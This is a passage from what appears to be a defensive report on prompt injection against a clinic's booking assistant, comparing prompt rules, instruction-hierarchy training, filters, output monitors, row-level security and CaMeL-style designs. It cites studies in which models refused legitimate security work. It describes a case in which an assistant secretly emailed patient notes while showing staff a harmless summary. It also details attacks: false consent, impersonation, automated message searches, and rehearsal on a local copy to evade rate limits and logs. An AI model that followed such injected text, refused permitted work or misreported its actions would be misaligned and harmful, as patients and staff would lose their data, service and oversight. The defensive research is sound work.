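| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 21.3% | 69.1% | 29.3% | 17.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.5% | 39.4% | 0.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 43.9% | 5.1% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
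| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 48.8% | 3.6% | 11.7% | 11.6% |

The claim of consent worked on every model, though less well than on the one it was designed for. The impersonation attack weakened more on other models, so the search had partly fitted it to GPT-4.1 mini. The identity checks worked poorly on the weaker models, probably because those models couldn't follow such detailed instructions. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. With the consent rule in place, gpt-oss-20b leaked more under impersonation when it reasoned longer, because it usually wrote at the start of its reasoning that it had consent.

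The attacks also worked in new situations once a model had adapted them. Across the 100 other scenarios, the false-consent attack raised leak velocity from 31.2% to 49.4%. The impersonation attack reached 17.6% against the consent rule, and 32.4% after the researchers used the most successful adaptations as guidance. The identity checks lowered that to 4.9%.

With those checks, the guarding agent at first ignored so many harmless messages that it responded helpfully to only 31.2% of them, compared with 93.4% under its original instructions. Adding one sentence that told it to deal promptly with anything that didn't involve sensitive information raised the figure to 96.2% without increasing the leaks.

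This study is closer to the clinic's problem than the others in this section because it measured whether an agent with tools disclosed private details. But the details were invented, the search covered only five scenarios, and the agent guarding the data was always allowed to read it. Nothing outside the model checked who was asking. The identity checks were only instructions to the model, so they worked only as well as the model followed them.

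### Finding a message that works

An attacker can use a program to search for a message that works, or to resend a working message to get other records or attack other companies' chatbots.

Cost does little to limit repeated attempts. In 2024, Hughes and colleagues could run their attack on GPT-4o with 100 attempts for $9, and it succeeded on half of the requests. Feng and colleagues report that three combinations of attack, target and judge needed 223, 320 and 484 attempts per request to succeed on 95% of the requests. Another combination passed 95% within 50 attempts, while the spelling changes against GPT-4.1 mini had not reached it after 1,000. On the clinic's website, the clinic pays for the assistant's replies, so the attacker pays only for her own program.

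A rate limit slows her down more. If the clinic allows 20 messages a day, 500 attempts take 25 days. The clinic could also suspend any account after 20 refused requests. With a 1% chance per attempt, she would have an 18% chance of success before losing the account, or 87% with ten accounts. How well a ban works therefore depends on how well the clinic controls new accounts. The clinic can require each account to belong to a registered patient, but an online shop that accepts any email address would gain much less from bans.

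Logs can help staff detect repeated attacks if someone reads them. Hundreds of messages with scrambled letters are easy to spot, and Hagendorff and colleagues note that filters can detect the meaningless strings some automated attacks produce. An attacking model that writes fluent, polite messages is harder to distinguish from a persistent patient.

A well-prepared attacker can avoid most of these limits by testing messages on her own copy of the booking assistant, built from the same model and a guess at its system prompt. She could then send the clinic only a message that worked on the copy. The clinic's rate limit would not slow her search, and its logs would not record it. The model's maker might notice the search and close her account, unless she can download the model and run it herself.

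Her rehearsal is useful only if the copy behaves like the original. Feng and colleagues tested strings of text generated by a model trained to attack Llama 3 8B. Within 1,000 attempts, the strings succeeded on all the requests against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 75% against GPT-4.1 mini. In the 2026 competition, 95 attacks that beat an open Qwen model all failed on closed models. A clinic can make rehearsal harder by not disclosing which model it uses, though a visitor may be able to guess.

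### Using the message again

A message that has worked once may not work the next time. When Hughes and colleagues sent their successful prompts again, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. If a message that fetched one patient's record worked equally often, the attacker would need about five attempts per record, or 200,000 messages for the clinic's 40,000 patients. At 20 messages a day, that would take 27 years.

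But the clinic can't rely on a message limit alone, because a single successful query can return the whole table. It would also need to limit how many rows each account can retrieve.

Whether an attack can be reused against other companies depends on how similar their chatbots are. Pedro and colleagues warned that many applications share similar prompt templates, which makes it easier for one message to work on several of them. An attacker can also collect many known jailbreaks and let software choose among them, which could work even if the most famous ones were blocked. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) tested such automated selection on 15 models, using bandit algorithms, which try several options and shift towards those that have worked. Even after the researchers removed the 60 most effective jailbreaks, leaving the ten least effective, the algorithms reached a success rate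 of about 50%, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

Attackers can reuse an attack without repeating its exact wording. Zhang and Yang adapted their attacks to new scenarios by showing a model earlier attacks as examples, and Chen and colleagues' software saved successful conversations to guide its later searches. A filter that recognised the original message could easily miss attacks derived from it.

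Updates are a more serious obstacle, because a stored message may stop working when a company changes its model or system prompt. The attacker then has to search again, but she can automate that too, so an update only delays her.

Logging exposes repeated attacks on one target more easily than attacks spread across many. If an attacker asks one clinic for thousands of records in turn, the pattern is visible in a single log. If the attacker instead sends one message to each of a thousand companies, every company sees one odd request, and only the model's maker or another shared supplier could notice the pattern.

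### Automated attacks outside the laboratory

Zhang and Yang ran one small test on a real product. They had GPT-5.1 operate a live Outlook account through OpenAI's Atlas browser, and used the impersonation attack to try to obtain a person's mental-health diagnosis. The attack succeeded in three of five attempts, and in the other two the agent flagged the consent as suspicious. This shows that the weakness isn't confined to the simulation, but five attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, and the researchers carried out the attacks themselves.

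In two of the criminal cases described earlier, the attacker could write a text once and use it many times. One used a claim of authorisation saved in a coding assistant's memory, and the other used phishing emails with hidden instructions. Neither case shows how often criminals run automated searches against chatbots like the clinic's. A company could get some idea by checking its own logs for accounts that send many versions of the same refused request.

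## Defences that train the model or filter text

The clinic can try to make each of patient 20417's attempts less likely to succeed by adding rules to the system prompt, marking text that came from outsiders, choosing a model trained to rank instructions by their source, or filtering the model's input and output. These measures don't change what the service account is allowed to read.

How well these defences appear to work depends heavily on the test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences and found that most of those that looked strong on fixed tests failed against adaptive attackers, who tune their attacks to the particular defence. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry. The reported attack success rates are for a determined attacker with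 plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to a filter's confidence scores, which the patient would never see.

### Rules in the system prompt

A rule in the prompt adds the least overhead of any defence, only a few tokens per request, and it works very well on some models. In one round of Leong's file-deletion tests, prompt-level defences cut GPT-4.1-mini's deletion calls from 100% of trials to 1%, and those of GPT-5.1, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro to zero.

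Leong also had another model reword the forged notice repeatedly, without showing that model the defence. Within 50 queries it found a wording that always got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest single defence. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 5 found nothing in 900 queries, though a different model did the rewording, so the two searches may not have been equally good.

Leong concludes that prompt-level defences depend on the model and need testing on each one. An earlier comparison seemed to show a sharper difference between models, with one defence protecting GPT-4.1-mini but hardly affecting GPT-5.1, and another doing the reverse. Leong no longer relies on it because the trial logs are missing. The clinic should still retest its rule whenever its supplier updates the model.

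Testers can also stop too soon. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated campaigns of 500 rounds against chatbots that had to keep information secret. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed. The strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds before the chatbot disclosed nearly everything, so a tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported that it was perfectly secure.

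### Marking untrusted text

Developers can put markers around part of the context, called spotlighting, to help the model tell the user's task from retrieved text. They can also repeat the user's request after the retrieved text, called sandwiching. Both methods add little overhead. David C notes that Microsoft found marking made injection harder, and that even simple XML tags around outside content can help.

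Nasr and colleagues tested both techniques on a benchmark for agents with tools. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks found by automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reminding the model of the user's task doesn't help when the planted text poses as a step in that task.

The clinic's software can reliably mark text from the "reason for visit" box as coming from the public. Marking can't stop patient 20417, however, because her chat messages are supposed to contain instructions.

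### Training the model to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training the model to prioritise the system prompt over user messages, and user messages over tool results.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" describes how researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both following and ignoring lower-ranking instructions. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to follow them all. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranking one. The trained model was 63% better at protecting its system prompt. It also resisted jailbreaks better, although the training data contained none, but it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

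OpenAI has since added a level for developers, such as the clinic, below its own system instructions. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the ranking exactly. Let *B*₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let *C*ᵢ be the set of replies that the instructions at level *i* allow, counting down from the most trusted. Then:

- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ, if the two sets have at least one reply in common;
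- *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁, if they have none.

A lower level can only narrow the choice of replies that higher levels allow. If patient 20417 asks for her appointment details in Zulu, some replies satisfy both her and the clinic, and the model should give one of them. If she asks for her neighbour's appointment details, no reply satisfies both, so the model should ignore her request.

Taken literally, the formula would also make the model follow an instruction in a booking form if no higher-priority instruction forbade the action. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore.

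Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini to follow simple rules, such as never revealing a PIN. An attacking model wrote a message meant to make GPT-5 mini break the rule, tried it, and revised it. A short program, rather than a judge model, then checked whether the reply obeyed the rule, which avoided errors by a judge. Afterwards, 127 paid workers attacked the trained model, adapting to its replies and earning a bonus for success.

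| System | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with an output monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

At these rates, an attacker would need roughly 67 attempts per success against the original model, 250 after training and 500 with the monitor. An attacker sending 20 messages a day would succeed about once every three days against the original model and once every 25 days with the monitor. But the workers attacked the same types of task that the model had trained on, so it might follow unfamiliar rules less reliably. The test also measured how often replies broke rules, not whether records leaked from a database.

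The trained model's resistance rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own fixed set of prompt injections, but only from 88% to 91% on CyberSecEval 2, an outside benchmark.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a summary for the public, lists the side effects under the heading "No capability regressions". Science and mathematics scores held up, but the share of chats in which the model beat OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71% to 66%, and a user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

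Guo and colleagues also tested the effect of training against needless refusal. Their training data included harmless requests that looked forbidden, and the model was penalised for refusing them. Without these requests, average resistance rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but correct handling of harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, a drop that a developer measuring only resistance would have missed.

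*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking of instructions to five levels and penalises violations of higher-ranked instructions more heavily. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes how to produce training examples by running small programs that carry out each of two instructions.

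Training has looked less effective on tests that its developers didn't choose. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained to resist injections, let through 2% of fixed attacks on one benchmark but 96% of Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar gap without an adaptive attacker. Every set-up it tested, with or without a defence, resisted all of the existing attacks selected for the test. On newly generated cases, SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter version failed 17.5% of the time, the same rate as the undefended system. The paper's rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that it used only about 40 cases.

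Ranking also depends on the surrounding software to label text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a trained model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, so training makes a labelling mistake more dangerous. In the RovoBlast attack, for example, text from a link reached the model as the employee's own message, so a model that ranked users above documents would have given it more weight.

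### Filters on the input

Most input filters are small classifiers trained to recognise injected instructions. They are easy to add, but it is hard to make them block attacks without also blocking ordinary work.

*PIArena* (2026) compares eight defences on several collections of tasks. The table shows results for six of them on Qasper, a set of questions about research papers. The task score runs from 0 to 1. In the adaptive attack, a second model rewrote the injection. PromptArmor in the table is a published defence that shares its name with the security company.

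| Defence | Task score, no attack | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 28% | 99% |
| PIGuard | 0.28 | 22% | 83% |
| PromptGuard | 0.28 | 25% | 79% |
| PromptArmor | 0.28 | 25% | 75% |
| SecAlign++ (a trained model) | 0.21 | 1% | 24% |
| DataSentinel | 0.04 | 1% | 4% |
| AttentionTracker | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |

The three filters that didn't interfere with ordinary use stopped few attacks, and the two that stopped nearly all attacks also ruined the system's answers when nobody was attacking it. A low attack success rate doesn't by itself show that a filter is usable, because a detector that blocks everything has a rate of 0% (*Semantic Overlays*, 2026).

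The trade-off isn't always so severe. In *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor and a DeBERTa classifier each let through 7.5% of the new attacks, but the system completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. PromptArmor's good result there and poor one in PIArena suggest that a vendor's figures from one benchmark are a poor guide to performance on another. *Semantic Overlays* cites a newer defence, WARD, whose developers report that PIArena's adaptive attack succeeded 1 to 6% of the time, though they don't name the model WARD protected.

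When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can block more honest messages than attacks. Suppose the clinic receives 1,000 honest messages and one attack a day, and its filter catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Each day the filter will block about ten honest messages and, on average, 0.9 attacks.

Nasr and colleagues got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Combining several filters didn't stop them. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, who may be most of the attackers the clinic faces. Filters can also be weak in languages other than English, as described earlier.

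### Checks on the output

Output checks have an advantage over input checks because they can detect the harm itself without having to recognise every way of asking for it.

The monitor in Guo and colleagues' test was a second copy of the model, which checked the whole conversation to see whether the reply had followed the ranking. This roughly doubles the number of model calls, and the patient has to wait for the check to finish. The researchers counted an attack as failed whenever the monitor flagged the reply, so the drop in the attack success rate from 11.7% to 7.1% doesn't show how many harmless replies the monitor would have blocked.

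On fixed tests, this monitor and similar additions helped the trained model little, and some made it less resistant and less capable. The monitor helped more against attackers who adapted, both the paid workers and a model trained to attack. Fixed tests can therefore understate a defence's effectiveness as well as overstate it.

The strongest result for any filter comes from *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, in which output filtering prevented any leaks in 15,000 adaptive attacks, while every tested defence that relied on the model failed.

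The clinic's problem is harder than guarding a single secret, because a filter can search a reply for a known password, but a diagnosis can appear in any wording or language. In the hospital audit described earlier, the attacker worked out from the name of a patient's medicine that she had depression. A filter on replies would also miss the booking-form theft, in which the assistant emailed the notes to an outsider and showed the receptionist an ordinary summary.

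Some defences check tool calls instead. MELON runs an agent normally, then runs it again with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to planted text, because the user's request was absent from the second run. The second run adds cost and delay to every request. Nasr and colleagues still got past MELON 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when their attack program used that knowledge.

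### Honest requests refused

In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* described how over-refusal hinders security teams. Its main example is the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Talos writes that the company's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, which delayed the response, and that an attacker with an unrestricted model doesn't face such refusals.

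According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant submitting real attack commands to commercial models. The providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then used GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Hugging Face reports that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures.

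*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such refusals are, using 2,390 legitimate requests from a contest in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused or gave vague answers to 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 43.8% for requests about strengthening a system's defences, one of the most urgent tasks.

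The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that fall may be chance, since a model may answer the same request on a second try. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. But similar claims usually worked in the criminals' logs that Talos analysed.

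Talos advises companies to measure how often their models refuse requests, and the clinic could do the same with ordinary requests from patients and receptionists. Talos also suggests automatically passing refused requests to a less restricted model. That suits a security team whose users are all employees, but on a public booking assistant it would send patient 20417's attacks to the model most likely to follow them.

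### Whether prompt injection can be eliminated

Writing for the National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, because models don't separate instructions from data. He advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Developers cite falling attack success rates, such as the fractions of 1% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, and argue that layers of defence make attacks require more effort. Guo and colleagues tested this by training a model to attack their improved version of GPT-5 mini. The attacking model's success rate rose throughout training, but more slowly when the output monitor was in place.

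These claims are compatible, because a success rate can fall a hundredfold without reaching zero, and David C himself recommends measures that make attacks harder. The disagreement doesn't divide government from industry, since Milad Nasr, who led the study that broke the 12 defences, is also one of Guo's co-authors. David C's argument shows that nothing guarantees the separation of instructions from data, but not how often a well-trained model must fail. The developers' failure rates come from particular tests and don't establish what a more persistent attacker would achieve.

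The most recent adaptive test suggests that attackers still succeed much more often when they can make more attempts. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, yet 13% of attacks against it succeeded with a budget of 150 queries, and 34% with the largest budget. On Gray Swan's tracker, which allowed up to 15 attempts, the success rate against it was 2.3%. The two tests also used different attacks, so the extra attempts may not explain the whole gap.

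The main disagreement is over how much a company may entrust to a model that rarely fails. David C argues that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model. For the clinic, that risk is one successful query that returns 40,000 records. He wants designers to concentrate on limits that don't depend on the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack on one such defence did no better than a standard attack.

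## Defences that enforce permissions outside the model

The limits that David C recommends all follow the rule that the chatbot's software takes the user's identity from the login, never from the conversation, and checks every action against that identity before carrying it out. Security engineers call a component that checks every action this way a reference monitor, provided the program it guards cannot bypass or alter it. This greatly reduces what an attacker can achieve by persuading the model, though the model remains as easy to persuade as before.

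### The clinic's assistant, repaired

Suppose the clinic adds a rule to its patients table that lets a database session read a row only if the row's patient number matches the session's. PostgreSQL and several other databases offer this feature, called row-level security. Patient 20417 then repeats her earlier attack.

1. She signs in with her password. The website's software opens a database session and marks it with her number, 20417.
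2. She claims to be the on-call doctor and asks for every patient's medical notes.
3. The model accepts the claim and writes a query for the whole table, with no condition on the patient number.
4. The database applies the rule to all 40,000 rows and returns one, her own.
5. The model writes a tidy handover note about patient 20417.

On the old system, the same false claim returned 40,000 rows. Now her program can get at most one row, however many new wordings it sends, because every query runs under her own number.

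The repair works only if the model's query cannot change the number on the session. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade the model to set it to 20418. Websites often reuse database connections, so the software must replace the number whenever it handles another patient's request. The assistant also must not log in as the database's administrator, because PostgreSQL lets administrators bypass row-level rules. The chatbot that told Synack's tester it was logged in as "postgres" would probably have bypassed them. The tested company's login page also accepted any name, which makes any permission check that relies on that login unreliable.

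Developers of text-to-SQL systems often assume that somebody else has set up such permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) observes that current systems focus on writing a correct query and rely on the database to filter out anything unauthorised later. Under the clinic's original service account, the database had no basis for filtering anything.

Enforcement in the database can make an assistant less helpful. Under the new rule, a patient who asks how many patients the clinic has will be told it has one. Fei, Yang and colleagues warn that such silently shortened results are hard to debug. They also describe a sales analyst who asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a correct query, but the database rejects it because it reads staff details that analysts may not see, and the analyst gets no usable answer. The clinic should therefore also tell the model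 who has signed in and what that person may read. The model can then write a permitted query or refuse politely, and if it does neither, the database still protects the other patients' records.

### Narrow accounts and fixed queries

The clinic can also restrict what the assistant's account may do. The assistant needs only appointment times and doctors' names, so its account doesn't need access to the medical notes. It needs permission to change bookings only if patients can rebook through the chat. Pedro and colleagues recommend giving the model the fewest privileges it can work with and moving sensitive information into tables or databases it can't reach.

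If an assistant only answers questions, the clinic should make the assistant's account read-only in the database itself. Code that searches each query for forbidden commands is a weaker protection. In their magazine article, Pedro and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in tools that developers had wrongly assumed were read-only.

With fixed queries, a developer writes each SQL statement in advance, such as "appointments for this patient after this date", and the model only chooses the statement and supplies the date. The software checks that the value supplied is a date and takes the patient number from the sign-in. This restores the protection of a parameterised query, which the clinic lost when it let a model write the statement. However, the assistant can answer only questions that the developer foresaw, which is probably acceptable for bookings but would frustrate an analyst who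 needs to ask new questions every day.

In some assistants, the model doesn't need to query the database. For example, the software can fetch a patient's own appointments when she signs in and put them in the model's context, which Pedro and colleagues call preloading. This suits small amounts of data, since a longer context costs more and takes longer to process.

### Documents, exits and approval

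Row-level security doesn't protect a separate store of documents, such as the one that held the confidential personnel letter. The software that searches that store has to check each document's list of permitted readers, and the clinic must update those lists when someone changes jobs. The software should remove passages the user isn't allowed to read before it puts any search results in the model's context. Otherwise the letter's secrecy depends on the model obeying an instruction not to mention those passages.

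The staff assistant also needs limits on where it can send data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that when a system permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still make it send sensitive data in a plausible email. The clinic could restrict the assistant's email tool to staff addresses, or to the address already on a patient's record when the message concerns only that patient.

Some measures limit the damage when another check fails:

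- The software can cap the number of rows each account retrieves. If a receptionist normally opens 60 records a day, it could stop her account at 200.
- A log should record who signed in, which query ran, which rows came back and where any message went. The software should write it, because a persuaded model might leave things out.
- For actions that are hard to undo, such as emailing medical notes, the software can wait for a person to approve. It should display the real recipient and the number of records, taken from the tool call, since the model's own description of the action may be false.

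Requiring human approval also has drawbacks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, counts reliance on people as a loss of automation, although it finds that researchers consider users better than models at judging what they intended. A receptionist who has to approve a hundred emails a day may also stop reading them.

### Checks on model-written queries

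Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain and tested them against the attacks on their job-listings site. Filtering rejects any query that does more than read data. Rewriting replaces a sensitive table in the query with a smaller version that contains only the current user's rows, so a request for every email address returns only that user's address. Preloading is described above. The fourth defence uses a guard model to check the query results for planted instructions before the results reach the main model.

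| Defence | Attacks it blocked | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Deleting or changing data, whether the user asked directly or planted text did | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Rewriting | Reading other users' data | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | Reading other users' data | Not reported |
| Guard model | Planted text that changed data or falsified an answer | About 0.43 seconds |

No single defence covered every attack in the study, but together they stopped them all. The guard's delay may be longer than the one in the table, since Pedro and colleagues report a total of 64 seconds for 60 prompts, or just over one second each.

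The four results are not equally reliable. Filtering and rewriting are done by ordinary code, so their results don't depend on the 2023 models in the study, but they do depend on the code finding every mention of a sensitive table. Row-level security avoids that problem because the database applies the rule itself. Pedro and colleagues left database permissions out of their toolkit only because developers can't set them from within LangChain. Their version of preloading still lets the model write a query if it judges the preloaded data insufficient, so the clinic would have to remove the query tool to rely on preloading alone.

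The guard detected 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. But its performance depended on the model and the prompt. When GPT-3.5 saw only the query results, it caught 55% of a smaller set of 60 attacks. It caught 88% when it also saw the user's question, and all 60 when it had to write down a thought before deciding. GPT-4's detection rate instead fell from 98% to 93%. The attackers hadn't designed these prompts to get past the guard, and adaptive attackers have beaten most filters of this kind.

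### Leong's reference monitor

Leong built a reference monitor to protect the agent that had deleted files after reading a forged notice. One part checks records from memory before they enter the agent's context. Each genuine record includes a code computed from its contents and a secret key. The software recomputes the code and discards any record whose code doesn't match, so a notice from an invented authority never reaches the model. Another part issues a token in advance that permits deletion in one directory for a limited time. It keeps the token hidden from the model and checks each of the model's deletion calls against it.

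Leong ran 1,350 trials with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a real directory of files. In 750 trials, the record was forged, altered, out of date, reused or unsigned, and the monitor rejected every one before calling a model. In another 150, a correctly signed record contained a deletion request, but the software had issued no token. The models tried to delete something in 105 of those trials but failed every time. Across all 1,350 trials, the agent removed no file outside a token's scope.

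These numbers show that the monitor worked as Leong designed it, but not how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. Its checks follow fixed rules, so they will reject a wrong or missing code, an old date or a reused record every time, and 750 rejections are little more informative than ten. Leong didn't test what happens if an attacker steals the key or obtains a token, or if two requests arrive at once.

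The tests exposed mistakes that a clinic's developers could also make. In 36 trials, the planted instruction named a shortcut inside the permitted directory that led to files outside it. An earlier version of the monitor compared only the text of the path and would have allowed all 34 of the resulting attempts. The newer version checked where the shortcut led and refused them. A filter on the clinic's queries would have the same weakness if it looked for the name of the patients table but overlooked a second name for the same data. In separate tests, Leong found and fixed an error that let a record dated ten minutes in the future pass the check for old records.

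Strict enforcement can also block legitimate work. The agent carried out an authorised deletion in 120 of 150 trials, and most of the failures came from a limit on the length of model replies. With a higher limit, it succeeded in 144. In another experiment, software sorted requests by their labelled source. This cut attack success from 18.5% to zero, but it also blocked every legitimate request from a user or tool for a privileged action.

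### Rules for a whole system

The clinic's staff assistant is allowed to read patients' notes and send email, but these actions can be harmful in sequence. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither users nor agents can change. Its system, SEAgent, labels every agent, tool and document store, for instance as sensitive or untrusted, and records how information moves between them. For each path, a rule can allow the next action, block it, or have SEAgent ask the user. The clinic could use such a rule to block an email whenever the assistant has read both a public form and a medical note.

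Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded on the benchmarks they used, and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection. IsolateGPT, an earlier design that puts each tool in its own compartment, lost up to 34% of task success in the same comparison. Ji and colleagues were testing their own system, and the result depends on somebody assigning the labels correctly. They also assume that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when an outsider prompts them to.

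### Separating plans from untrusted text

Most of these measures let the model plan its next step after reading hostile text. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, fixes the plan before the system reads any such text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a receptionist asks the staff assistant to summarise today's appointments and email the summary to Dr Osei.

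1. A privileged model reads only the receptionist's request and writes a short program: fetch the appointments, summarise the reasons for the visits, and email the result to Dr Osei.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as the summary.
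4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before every tool call, a policy written in code examines those labels and allows or refuses the call.

The outsider's instruction in the booking form reaches only the quarantined model. The instruction can make the summary misleading, but it can't add a second email, because the program has already set the steps.

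Willison proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, and Nikolaou and colleagues explain why it isn't sufficient alone. Suppose the receptionist asks the assistant to send Mrs Lind's test results to the address in her latest message, but an outsider has forged that message. The plan is correct, but the results would go to the outsider's address. CaMeL labels the address as coming from an outside message and the results as readable only by Mrs Lind and the staff, so a policy can refuse to send them.

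*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without those policies. CaMeL blocked every attack when they were on, but 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5 when they were off. In two further cases, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, which gave the untrusted text control of the tools again.

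### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, but later reruns showed large losses. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences with 15 open models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks. They ran 13,935 attacks against each defence.

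| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but it completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent and used more than three times as many tokens. Much of the drop in completed tasks came from programs that wouldn't run, which happened in 68% of cases with Granite 4.2 8B. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, and within the Gemma 4 family the share of failed programs fell from 22.9% on the smallest model to 3.3% on the largest. A clinic that uses a leading commercial model would probably lose fewer tasks, though these reruns can't show how many fewer. *AgentSys* (2026) found a similar loss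 with GPT-4o mini, an older commercial model. In that test, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed only about 30% of tasks and used more than seven times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Fixing the plan in advance is especially awkward when the agent can't know what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and the planner had to write long programs to cover every possible situation. On 17 tasks, the models wrote about 456,000 tokens with CaMeL and 13,000 without it, although the agent with CaMeL had up to five attempts at each task. The clinic's routine bookings are much more predictable than this kind of computer use.

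### CaMeL's successors

CaMeLoT, a system by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks CaMeL's program before any of it runs. It converts the program into a map of every order in which the steps could happen, then tests the map against rules that cover the whole task. The clinic could require, for example, that the assistant email medical notes only after a doctor has approved sending them. CaMeL checks each tool call as it comes up, so it might detect a missing approval only after doing most of the work. CaMeLoT detects it at the start and sends the model an example of the faulty sequence so the model can repair its plan. However, CaMeLoT simplifies loops in the program, so it may reject some safe plans.

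CapLite, the last system in the table, is Xu and colleagues' own. Its model has a simpler task, which is to list the actions the user's request calls for rather than write a program. The agent then looks up any information it needs. Before each action, code checks that every recipient, amount and record number appears exactly in the user's request. If the receptionist writes "Email the rota to osei@clinic.example", the software sends it. If she writes "Email the man with the sore knee", the software has to ask her to confirm the address because it isn't in her request.

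CapLite's record of no successful attacks follows from its design, but planted text can still affect the wording of a message or the final answer. Xu and colleagues did not count 20 attacks per model that sought only to insert a sentence into the answer. CapLite also completed fewer than half as many tasks as the undefended agent. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the model's list lacked an action the task required.

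Two other results suggest that enforcement can reduce task completion by less. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested a layer that checks an agent's delegated permissions. It reports that task completion fell by 8.6 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentDojo when a simulated person could approve risky actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports near-perfect security and no drop in task completion for a design called RANDORI. Other researchers would need to repeat both tests before a company could rely on the results.

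### Harm through permitted actions

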